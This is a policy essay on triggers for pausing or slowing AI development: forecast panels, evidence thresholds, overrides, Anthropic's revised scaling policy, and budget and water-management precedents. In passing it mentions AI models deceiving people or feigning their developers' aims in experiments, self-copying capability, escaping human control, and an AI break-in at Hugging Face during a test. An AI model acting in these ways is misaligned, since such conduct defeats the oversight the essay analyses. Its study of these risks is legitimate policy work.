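Learning from harm is tolerable when the first incidents are small. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is good at fraud. The first frauds would prompt banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before losses grew very large. He therefore reserves tripwires for capabilities that could do enormous damage despite such countermeasures. An engineered pandemic is the clearest example, because the first one could kill a million people.

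### Ways round an evidence trigger

Evidence can also be ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's. A company with a stake in how the evidence is read can add to the ambiguity, most simply by testing its models badly, as described in the previous section.

A company can also avoid tests that might go wrong. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that if a company must stop work when evidence of danger appears, it has a reason not to release its models or try them on tasks where they might misbehave. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the kind of test that such a company would skip.

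A company can also avoid a rule by splitting a system into parts. Suppose a rule applies to any model trained with more than 100 units of computing power. A company trains three models with 40 units each, one to plan, one to write code and one to check the results, and has them work together. The rule covers none of them, though together they may be more capable than a single model that it does cover. The regulator could instead test the combined system or add up the company's total computing power, but the total would also include a lot of harmless work.

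A trigger can fail without anyone trying to evade it, because AI systems keep improving after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three main ways this happens. First, a model can do more computing on each question. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on its answers. Second, developers can improve the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Third, some users have resources the developer lacks, such as classified data on pathogens. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

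Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 hours at release, below a trigger of 53 hours. A month later, somebody publishes software that doubles the model's horizon to 60 hours. The regulator immediately loses 3.6 months of warning, and if the company tests only before release, nobody will notice. Such software spreads freely once people know how to build it, and building it costs very little compared with training a model.

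A regulator can require new tests at fixed intervals and whenever someone finds a better way to use the model. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that tests measure what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, rather than what the model can do. Even then, they doubt that developers can anticipate everything, and they recommend forecasting how much unused capability a model has. Following this advice would make an evidence trigger depend partly on a forecast again, and the people best placed to make that forecast would still work for the developer.

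### Forecast triggers for floods and droughts

Outside AI, governments and aid agencies already use forecasts to make expensive decisions. One of the best-known examples is the management of the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Every month the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, publishes a projection of reservoir levels over the next two years. Under the rules that applied until 2026, the August projection determined the next year's water deliveries. If it showed Lake Mead between 1,050 and 1,075 feet above sea level on the coming January 1, it triggered a first-level shortage, and lower levels triggered larger cuts.

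Circle of Blue's *Colorado River Forecasts Not a Crystal Ball* reports that the August 2021 projection triggered the first such shortage, which meant mandatory cuts for Arizona, Nevada and Mexico. For 2026, Arizona had to give up 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of its yearly share, while Nevada lost 7% and Mexico 5% (Moran 2025, *More Dire Colorado River Reservoir Forecasts Reinforce Urgent Need for Action*).

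None of the first four shortages rested on a mistaken forecast, since Lake Mead started each year from 2022 to 2025 below 1,075 feet. But this forecast is easy to get right, so the trigger is close to one that waits for evidence. A huge reservoir changes slowly, the projection looks only four and a half months ahead, and by August the spring snowmelt has already arrived.

Longer forecasts for the same river have done much worse. *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study* (Kuhn and Schmidt, 2025) examines a year-old projection for Lake Powell, the next large reservoir upstream. The projection was 10.36 million acre-feet at the end of July 2025, but the lake held 7.46 million and stood 38 feet lower than projected. When a forecast is too high in this way, the alarm comes late. Kuhn had argued four years earlier that the assumptions behind the projections did not fully reflect how climate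 change was drying out the basin, and no pooling rule would have corrected an assumption built into the model.

The agency doesn't present the projection as a prediction. "We're not saying that this is what we think is going to happen," one of its officials told Circle of Blue. Because the rule ties the cuts to the output of a published method, the states don't have to agree about the future, and an official who wanted a different result would have to change the method publicly.

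The people facing the cuts can still influence the trigger by using less water. The projection for 2026 was 1,055.88 feet, less than six feet above the level at which deeper cuts begin. Know Your Water News' *Reclamation declares Tier 1 shortage for 2026* credits water users in Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico with avoiding those cuts by conserving. This is the one kind of manipulation that a designer should welcome. Ideally, an AI trigger would work similarly, and a company's easiest way to avoid a pause would be to make its models safer. Unlike the water level, though, the result of a safety test is often easy to fake.

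New guidelines cover 2027 and 2028, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *August 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026).

Humanitarian agencies use forecasts to release money before a disaster. In July 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund provided about $5 million for Bangladesh before severe flooding on the Jamuna River. Under the plan, aid agencies would get ready after a forecast issued about ten days before the expected flood, and act after a second forecast about five days before it.

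These schemes accept some false alarms from the start. When the Red Cross set one up in Uganda in 2015, it chose the trigger partly by asking how often its staff would be willing to act in vain. The answer depends on the action, because if no flood comes, water-purification tablets can be kept for a later one, but an evacuation is wasted.

Nobody has a long record of how often flood-forecast triggers misfire, because a trigger meant for a one-in-five-year flood should go off only about twice a decade in any one place. Planners instead run the forecasting model on past years and compare the results with the floods that occurred. A regulator can't do the same for AI, because there are no past AI disasters to test the forecasts against.

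### Preparing on a forecast, acting on evidence

The Bangladesh plan suggests a compromise for AI. A forecast could start preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, while costly action, such as a pause, could wait for evidence. The government might draft the pause order, hire inspectors, choose which data centres they would visit, and pay for better tests. If the danger never appeared, the government would have wasted some money, but no company would have had to stop.

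Preparation also lets the evidence trigger fire later. Suppose the regulator finishes four of its six months of work in advance. It then needs only two months' warning, so for a danger that begins at 167 hours, the evidence trigger can rise from 53 hours to 114. Models are also about two months from reaching 40 hours, so a government that had already prepared could still respond to a danger at that level.

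Interested forecasters have less power over the first stage, preparation. If preparation costs $200 million and raises the chance of preventing a $100 billion incident by 50 percentage points, the threshold is 0.4% under the formula from the first section. A cautious designer might set it at 5%. On the invented panel of ten, the two developer employees could cancel a pause by answering 0%, which lowers the mean to 9.6%, but preparations would still go ahead because the mean would remain above 5%.

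The employees would also have less reason to lie. The one with $2 million of shares would lose $400,000 in a pause, but only $10,000 if news of the preparations cut the share price by half a percent. Saying 1% instead of 8% costs her about $49, so the lie pays only if it has at least a 0.5% chance of changing the decision, compared with about one in 8,000 for the pause. (If she thinks preparation makes a pause more likely, some of the $400,000 comes back into the calculation.)

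A low threshold is easier for pause advocates to reach. If the trigger used the mean forecast, one member of ten could start the preparations by forecasting 50%, even if the other nine forecast 0%. Using the median would prevent this false alarm, which would cost $200 million, compared with $10 billion for a false pause.

The weakness of this approach is that some preparations are slow and difficult. Karnofsky's safeguards against misuse and theft can take a long time to build, and some require inventions that nobody has made yet. If a forecast triggers only the quick, easy work, the government may have a pause order ready when the evidence arrives but no way to secure the paused models.

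The second stage can also be evaded in all the ways an evidence trigger can, and it needs frequent tests. Models would go from 114 hours to 167 in two months, so a regulator that tested them quarterly could miss the whole interval.

Here is how the main designs compare for a danger at 167 hours, if a full response takes six months:

| Design | When it starts | How an interested party can bend it | Cost if there was no danger |
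|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | When the pooled forecast reaches 10% | Two employees who say 1% can cancel it | A whole pause |
| Evidence only | At 53 hours, in about 3.5 months | Poor tests, split systems, gains after training | A whole pause, if the tests overstate the danger |
| Two stages | Preparation on a forecast of 5%; the pause process at 114 hours, in about 7.5 months | Mostly through the tests | Usually just the preparation |
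| Limit with no trigger | At once | Lobbying over the limit; undeclared computers | The cost of the limit for as long as it lasts |

### Limits that apply without a trigger

The last design, which Lifland calls unconditional pacing, sets a limit without a separate trigger. His example is a rule that companies may spend no more than 10% of their computing power on AI research for as long as AI is rapidly improving itself. Conditional pacing also requires a trigger, such as a worrying risk assessment, so it might restrict one company but not another, or the same company one week and not the next. He calls the option in between quasi-conditional pacing, in which officials adjust the limit as they learn more, without having said in advance what would make them do so.

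An unconditional limit applies whatever the forecasts are, so skewing a forecast can't change whether it applies. People with a stake will still lobby over where the limit should be, but they have to do it in public while lawmakers write the rule, and they can't reopen the question every month by submitting a new forecast.

Whether it makes sense to drop the condition depends largely on whether you think it has already been met. If the threshold for a pause is 10% and you put the risk at 15%, a panel can only confirm what you believe or wrongly overrule you. Westover, writing on AI Futures Project's blog, is in this position, as he thinks the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed isn't safe. Someone who puts the risk at 2% will see the same limit as a large and certain loss for little benefit.

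Westover mainly criticizes a kind of conditional pacing that relies on safety cases. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which sounds stricter than an ordinary evidence trigger.

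Westover expects that auditors would end up approving dangerous projects. Nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let the work continue. They might also treat companies differently for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

He also thinks safety cases would stop companies too late. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Someone could steal a company's methods before the company had deployed anything dangerous. And a promise to stop later does little to persuade a rival, or China, to stop as well, whereas a company that slows down now has shown that it is serious.

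Most of this seems right, but the objection about judgement also applies to a panel of forecasters. It applies a little to Westover's own proposals too, since somebody has to choose the limit. As a stopgap, he suggests banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, banning them from using models made after January 2026 for it, or capping the computing power they spend on it at between zero and 10% of what they spend at the end of 2026. These options would slow progress by very different amounts. He would prefer a competent organisation to adjust the pace continuously, but doesn't think anyone could agree on one or write it into law. He also concedes that safety cases might sometimes stop work for too long, but a fixed limit could do that too.

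Lifland also warns that if a company can't train large models for six months but its researchers keep finding better methods, it will have a stock of unused improvements when the limit ends, and its next model may be a sudden jump in capability. Thieves could also take the improvements in the meantime. Any pause with a release condition has this problem, since the month after it ends may be the most dangerous. This is the main reason Lifland would restrict research as well as training.

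### Waiting periods

The unconditional limit with the most support inside the industry is a delay before companies can use a new model to help build the next one. In November 2026, Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He wants to prevent a runaway process in which each model builds its successor without humans understanding it.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no incident prompted the delay.

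Two sets of projections suggest that the effects would be modest:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the first two columns) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's median estimates, which have wide uncertainty. The last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Both sets of estimates use AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent evidence. A 60-day wait can delay ASI by more than 60 days because it applies again to each new generation of models. The total delay isn't a great deal longer because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is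 only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not.

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practising. Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would total 84 days.

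The rule also contains a small evidence trigger. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic applies its version to each model that advances the frontier. A company could release a series of slightly better models, none significantly better than the last, and never have to wait. Lifland's projections assume that the wait covers every improvement, however small. The wait would also be hard to enforce, because auditors would have to check that the company wasn't running the new model for research on any of its computers, that customers' copies weren't being used for the research instead, and that the company wasn't borrowing a rival's model.

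Amodei doesn't want a longer stop. He writes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are so great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The worry about rivals is serious for any commitment that binds only one country. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, which would cover a waiting period but not a long pause. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and therefore an international agreement. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

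Amodei adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe development was possible, "we would stop". That is also a forecast trigger, with no stated threshold and only one forecaster, who runs the company that would have to stop.

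## Who can override a commitment once its trigger fires

Without a threshold, nobody could prove that Amodei had broken his promise to stop. A precise threshold would fix that, but somebody must still carry out the action when the trigger fires, and by then they may find it much less attractive than when they promised it. An override is a decision not to carry out the action, or to end it early. Some overrides are sensible because forecasts can be wrong, so the designer needs to allow those and make the others difficult.

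### Why a sensible promise is tempting to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams to protect houses there. But once the houses are there, building the dams is better than letting them flood, and people who foresee this build anyway. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the time comes to keep it.

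A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Much of its value comes before the trigger fires, because it gives companies a reason to build safeguards early and avoid the pause. Companies that expect the government to back down won't bother. If hospitals and banks have come to depend on the companies' models by then, backing down may be the better choice. A company's own promise is even more tempting to break. It reassures regulators and attracts staff as soon as the company publishes it, so by the time a pause is due, the company has already had most of the benefit.

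Write *C* for what the action costs the person who must take it, *B* for what the action is worth to them, and *K* for what they would lose by breaking the promise. They will keep it if

*C* − *B* < *K*.

In the earlier example, a $10 billion pause would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. If the forecast chance of that disaster is 12%, the pause prevents $12 billion of expected damage. Suppose the minister in charge counts only half of this, because the disaster might not happen until after she has left office. To her the pause is worth $6 billion and costs $10 billion, so she prefers to cancel it by a margin of $4 billion, even though cancelling would leave the country $2 billion worse off on average. She will go ahead with the pause only if the lost votes, lawsuits and embarrassment from cancelling would matter more to her than that $4 billion.

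Companies can lobby to reduce the political penalty for cancelling a pause, without changing any forecast. A company that would lose $300 billion in a pause can easily afford a campaign to persuade voters that the panel is biased and the alarm is false. If the minister would have faced a penalty equivalent to $6 billion for cancelling, and the campaign reduces it to $3 billion, she cancels the pause.

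### Overrides that are allowed but costly

Making the promise unbreakable would force the government to carry out the pause even in circumstances that nobody had imagined. The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a better arrangement in a 1992 paper on central banks. In her model, a government hands control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty is large enough to deter it in ordinary times, leaving the banker free to set rates as she likes, but not in a severe crisis.

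The same idea works for the minister if cancelling costs her the equivalent of $6 billion, equal to the benefit she ignores. She then goes ahead with the $10 billion pause. If a pause would instead cost $25 billion because so many hospitals now rely on the models, she cancels it, and the country is $13 billion better off. At a forecast of 12%, she makes the right decision whatever the pause costs.

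But at a forecast of 30% she ignores $15 billion of benefits, so a $6 billion penalty is too small. She would cancel any pause that cost more than $21 billion, although the country would benefit from one costing less than $30 billion. An override should therefore become harder as the forecast rises.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the central banker, because in a crisis the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. A regulator might similarly soften a pause to stop the minister from cancelling it, perhaps by halting only the largest training runs. This could be a reasonable compromise, but it would be much worse if the forecasters also gave way and kept their forecast at 9% because they expected the minister to ignore 12%.

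### The case for discretion

The strongest reason to allow overrides is that a threshold chosen years in advance may be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided a year later that this ability, at the level first considered, didn't need them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more tests. If the company was right, keeping the original promise would have spent effort on unnecessary safeguards.

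How much harm early commitment does depends on what the people making it don't know. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), an AI company divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. A regulator must fix the division before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 possibilities and compared the regulator's choice in each with the best fixed division it could have chosen with full knowledge. Committing early raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, and by as much as 5.9 points where it does.

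Gan's results suggest that rigidity can do more harm than ignorance. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The best fixed division paid for by customers reduces this to about 58%, but one that starts with much more safety research and cuts it back later reduces it to 51%. A regulator could write such a schedule into the original commitment without leaving anything to discretion. Gan's regulator is unsure only about safety research, but a real one may also be unsure whether the danger exists, which is a much stronger reason to want an override.

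A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), observes that a risk ceiling and a deadline each fix one outcome and leave another uncertain. If a government promises to pause until the risk falls below 10%, nobody knows how long the pause will last, while a promise to pause for six months leaves open how much risk will remain. A government that promised both might have to break one of them, so it should say in advance which promise it would keep.

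Another common reason for wanting an override is that rivals carry on during a pause, but a designer can easily foresee this and account for it in the threshold. By the first section's formula, the $10 billion pause had a threshold of 10% because it removed all the risk of a $100 billion disaster. If rivals carried on and the pause removed only a fifth of the risk, the threshold would be 50%. The commitment could therefore set the threshold at 10% if the main rivals have agreed to stop and at 50% if they haven't.

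How much a country gives up by stopping first is also disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage over China comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than from a few months' lead in research. A slowdown would use up some of the research lead but leave the computers in place. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China can pool its computing power and American companies can't.

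An override can also protect against a manipulated forecast. As earlier sections showed, one captured member of a panel that uses the mean can trigger a pause alone, and an obvious lie should not stop an industry. But an override helps only if whoever holds it can tell false alarms from real ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are false, and the rest signal a real 30% risk. Pausing for a false alarm wastes $10 billion, while cancelling a justified pause loses the country $20 billion on average. A minister who catches four in five false alarms then does more good than harm only if she cancels fewer than about 13% of justified pauses. Under heavy lobbying, she could easily cancel more than that. Using a median, which is harder to manipulate, would reduce the need for an override.

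### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's policy is the best-known test of such a promise in AI. Williams and Freund explain that the original version required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

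Anthropic kept the part of the promise that it says it could carry out alone at reasonable cost. In May 2025 it introduced its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It wasn't sure that its models had passed the threshold but acted as a precaution. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop stronger safeguards.

The higher levels would have been much harder to meet. The company says some of the safeguards might have been impossible without help from other companies or governments. It cites a RAND report that found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but found that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It considered defining the higher levels so that they were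 easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine their purpose.

So in February 2026, version 3 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company now states that it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone. Its argument is that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote of preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". (Ulysses had himself tied to a mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told his crew to ignore him if he asked them to untie him.)

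Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It had not reached the higher levels, so it was changing the promise before it came due. That is more honest than waiting and then breaking it, and it gave critics time to object. It was also easier, because the company had no alarming forecast or test result to defy in public. A commitment therefore offers little protection if the company can easily rewrite it before the trigger fires, even if overriding it afterward would be hard.

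Some critics thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless, and raises the question of why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public later that year, so it could evidently withstand the consequences of breaking the promise, including any loss of trust.

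Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor has a better safeguard that would take few resources to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

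The first of these promises will rarely apply, because companies keep their best models secret and Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence about all of them. Even if the promise did apply, Anthropic would face enormous pressure to resume. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a scenario in which the company delays its next model while it has a two-month lead, and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value each day. Over two months, that would total about $120 billion. In the scenario, the company probably tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training runs.

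The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and an outside trust that helps choose the board must also approve. This requirement limits their power, though the directors still have a duty to look after the company.

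The chief executive and the same employee also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Since version 3 came out, they have revised the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July 2026. The July revision made clear that the threshold would not be met if AI were dramatically speeding up research but other things had slowed it down, so that overall progress was no faster than before. That may be a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it shows how a company could move a threshold as its models approached it. To Anthropic's credit, it told securities regulators four months later that it had met the revised threshold.

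### When a rival moves first

Other companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks earlier. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote.

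These clauses have a good justification, since a careful company may reduce the risk very little by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. But when every company has such a clause, the first to give way frees the others from their commitments. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of giving way first under pressure, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Companies also have a commercial reason to believe that a rival's safeguards are worse than their own, and the clauses leave that judgement to them.

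*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which one company's dangerous model makes its rivals more careful instead of less. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other companies, which pause related work too. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In its simplest version the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so any company could still refuse. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding them would pause work across the industry.

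### Have past conditions already been met?

Some critics of AI companies argue for retroactive if-then commitments, meaning those a reasonable person would have written in 2020, before so much money was at stake. One such commitment might be to pause development if AI systems appear to deceive people or pretend to share their developers' aims. Models have since done this in experiments, or something very close to it, and development has continued. These critics argue that companies should act as though they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed.

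Warnings lose their force as people get used to each new ability, and since models reach it gradually, there is never an obvious day to stop. The argument also covers a system that only looks dangerous, which is when a pause would be most useful.

Someone who writes the condition afterwards already knows which events happened, so they can choose deception as the condition and leave out any condition from 2020 that AI still hasn't met. Researchers have also learned a lot from weak models that misbehaved in tests, and a pause in response to the first example might have delayed that work without preventing much harm. Anthropic would make the same argument about its threshold for models that copy themselves. But a company would say "we now know this isn't dangerous" whether it had learned something or merely wanted to carry on.

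Retroactive conditions are poor evidence that anyone broke a promise, since nobody made one. They are more useful for testing a new commitment. Before signing, a company could be asked which events of the past five years would have triggered the commitment, and whether it would have wanted to stop. If none would have, the threshold may be too high. If several would have and the company is glad it carried on, it probably won't stop when a future event triggers the commitment.

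### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In December 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which tied spending cuts to government forecasts in order to eliminate the federal budget deficit by 1991. The law set a maximum deficit for each year. If the forecast deficit for the coming year exceeded the maximum by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts would close the gap, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security, interest on the debt and several programmes for the poor were exempt. Congress could suspend the cuts in a war or a recession.

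Senator Warren Rudman called the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law, which he co-sponsored, "a bad idea whose time has come". Its automatic cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that Congress and the president would agree on a better way to reduce the deficit.

The first problem with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 was who could trigger its spending cuts. The president's budget office and Congress's budget office each made a forecast and reported to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing agency. The Comptroller General reviewed their work and reported the cuts required, and the president had to order them. In July 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned that working out the cuts was executive work because it required interpreting the law and judging the facts, and that Congress could not give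 such work to an official it could remove.

The law included a fallback in case of such a ruling, under which the cuts would happen only if Congress voted for them. Congress did vote to keep the $11.7 billion of cuts already made that year. But the fallback removed the law's most important feature, which was that cuts went ahead if Congress did nothing.

In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving the decision to the president's budget office. This satisfied the court, but the forecaster now worked for a president who wanted to avoid cuts to his own programmes. Congress also raised the deficit targets and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

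| Fiscal year | Original target ($ billion) | Target after 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | 172 | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | 144 | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the target every year. Because the trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, nothing happened if the deficit later turned out larger. An optimistic assumption about growth was therefore as useful as a real saving for avoiding the trigger, and much less painful. The president's budget for 1990 forecast a deficit just within the $100 billion target, and the actual deficit was more than twice as large. A weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks explain part of the gap. Congress also used accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday into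 a different fiscal year.

By the autumn of 1990, even the official forecast required cuts of about $85 billion, which neither party would accept. After a long fight, they agreed on a package of tax rises and spending cuts and replaced the deficit targets with the Budget Enforcement Act. The new law made Congress responsible for its own decisions instead of for a forecast of the economy, by capping the spending that Congress approves each year and requiring Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

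The old law had some effect. The deficit fell by almost a third in 1987, although a one-off rise in tax revenue helped, and the threat of $85 billion in cuts pushed the parties towards a deal. But optimistic forecasts had postponed the cuts until they were too large to carry out. An AI trigger could fail in the same way. If low forecasts delay a two-week pause for a year, safeguards may fall so far behind that only a very long pause would be enough, and a government that avoided the short pause is unlikely to order a long one.

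### A board that nobody joined

Congress tried again with Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which was to have 15 expert members. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would forecast how fast spending per patient would grow. If the forecast exceeded a target, the board had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. The Senate could waive that requirement only by a three-fifths vote.

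The designers planned for inaction by requiring the health secretary to make a proposal if the board didn't. Leaving the board empty therefore wouldn't stop the savings, and in fact nobody ever joined it.

The trigger never fired, because Medicare spending grew more slowly than expected. In 2016 the programme's trustees forecast that it would fire for the first time in 2017, but it didn't. Congress repealed the board in February 2018, as part of a large budget law, before it had proposed any cuts. Opponents included doctors and hospitals who feared lower payments, and politicians who disliked giving such power to unelected people.

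The board's history suggests that a commitment is at risk even during a long period when its trigger doesn't fire and it requires nothing of anyone. The people who would have lost money kept lobbying, while those who would have benefited had little reason to notice. The law made it hard to override one year's savings but left Congress free to abolish the whole arrangement by ordinary legislation. An AI commitment whose trigger didn't fire for eight years would face the same risk, particularly if the companies it covered had grown much larger.

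### What frightened governments might do

The opposite danger is that politicians do too much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects them to try to slow AI down soon, either because its progress alarms them or because harmful incidents keep happening. He doubts that worries about China will still hold back Congress or the president. If nobody has prepared a good method, politicians may shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or tell chief executives that AI systems may no longer improve themselves.

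Leicht opposes a pause because he thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position. He would prepare three milder tools and use them in sequence: limits on the resources for AI development, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He also argues that pacing development this way might suit people who want AI to advance, because it could save the industry from something close to nationalisation.

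Companies could support a triggered commitment because a law that specifies a 60-day pause and a way to end it gives a minister less excuse to improvise a ban during a crisis. According to Leicht, political support for pacing also rises and falls from week to week, so if a commitment needed a new vote when its trigger fired, the outcome would depend on the timing.

### Designing the override

These cases differ mainly in who declared that the trigger had been met, and in what happened if nobody did anything.

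| Commitment | Who declared the trigger met | If nobody acted | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The company | Development continued | Revise the policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and policy officer | Development continues | Lose the lead; revise the policy |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1985 | Comptroller General | Cuts happened | Suspension in war or recession; new law |
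| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1987 | President's budget office | Cuts happened | The same, plus an optimistic forecast |
| Medicare board, 2010 | Medicare's chief actuary | Savings happened | Equal savings; three-fifths of the Senate; repeal |

Whoever declares the trigger met should have as little discretion as possible. An administrator could publish the panel's median and compare it with the threshold, leaving the argument to the forecasters and to whoever holds the override. The administrator also needs legal authority, and it makes sense to settle who has it before the trigger fires. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an American panel whose members Congress could remove probably couldn't order a pause. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog doubts that any existing statute would allow a pause, and estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years to create. Another commenter replied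 that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

A pause is harder to make automatic than a budget cut, because somebody has to stop the computers. Governments could solve this by requiring a permit for each large training run and having all permits lapse 30 days after the forecast reached 10%, unless the government renewed them. A minister who wanted to avoid blame could then no longer prevent the pause by doing nothing. But a false alarm would also take effect automatically, so this works best with a rule for pooling forecasts that is hard to manipulate.

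Requiring a supermajority makes weak overrides much rarer while blocking few strong ones. Suppose a council of nine votes on each override, and each member has a 40% chance of supporting a weak case and a 90% chance of supporting a strong one. With a simple majority, the council approves 27% of weak cases. If seven votes are required, it approves only 2.5% of weak cases and still approves 95% of strong ones. But if lobbying raises each member's chance of supporting a weak case to 70%, the council approves 46% of weak cases even with the seven-vote rule. These figures assume that members decide independently, which colleagues under the same pressure may not. The council could also require eight votes when the forecast is above 20%, since overriding a higher forecast should be harder.

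An override should also expire quickly. If the risk is 12% a year and spread evenly, carrying on for another 30 days adds about one percentage point. After those 30 days, the council would have to vote again with new forecasts and publish its reasons each time. It should state which part of the forecast it rejects and what evidence would change its mind. Its reasons should be claims that others can check, such as "The panel relied on a test that we have repeated with a different result," rather than "The national interest requires it."

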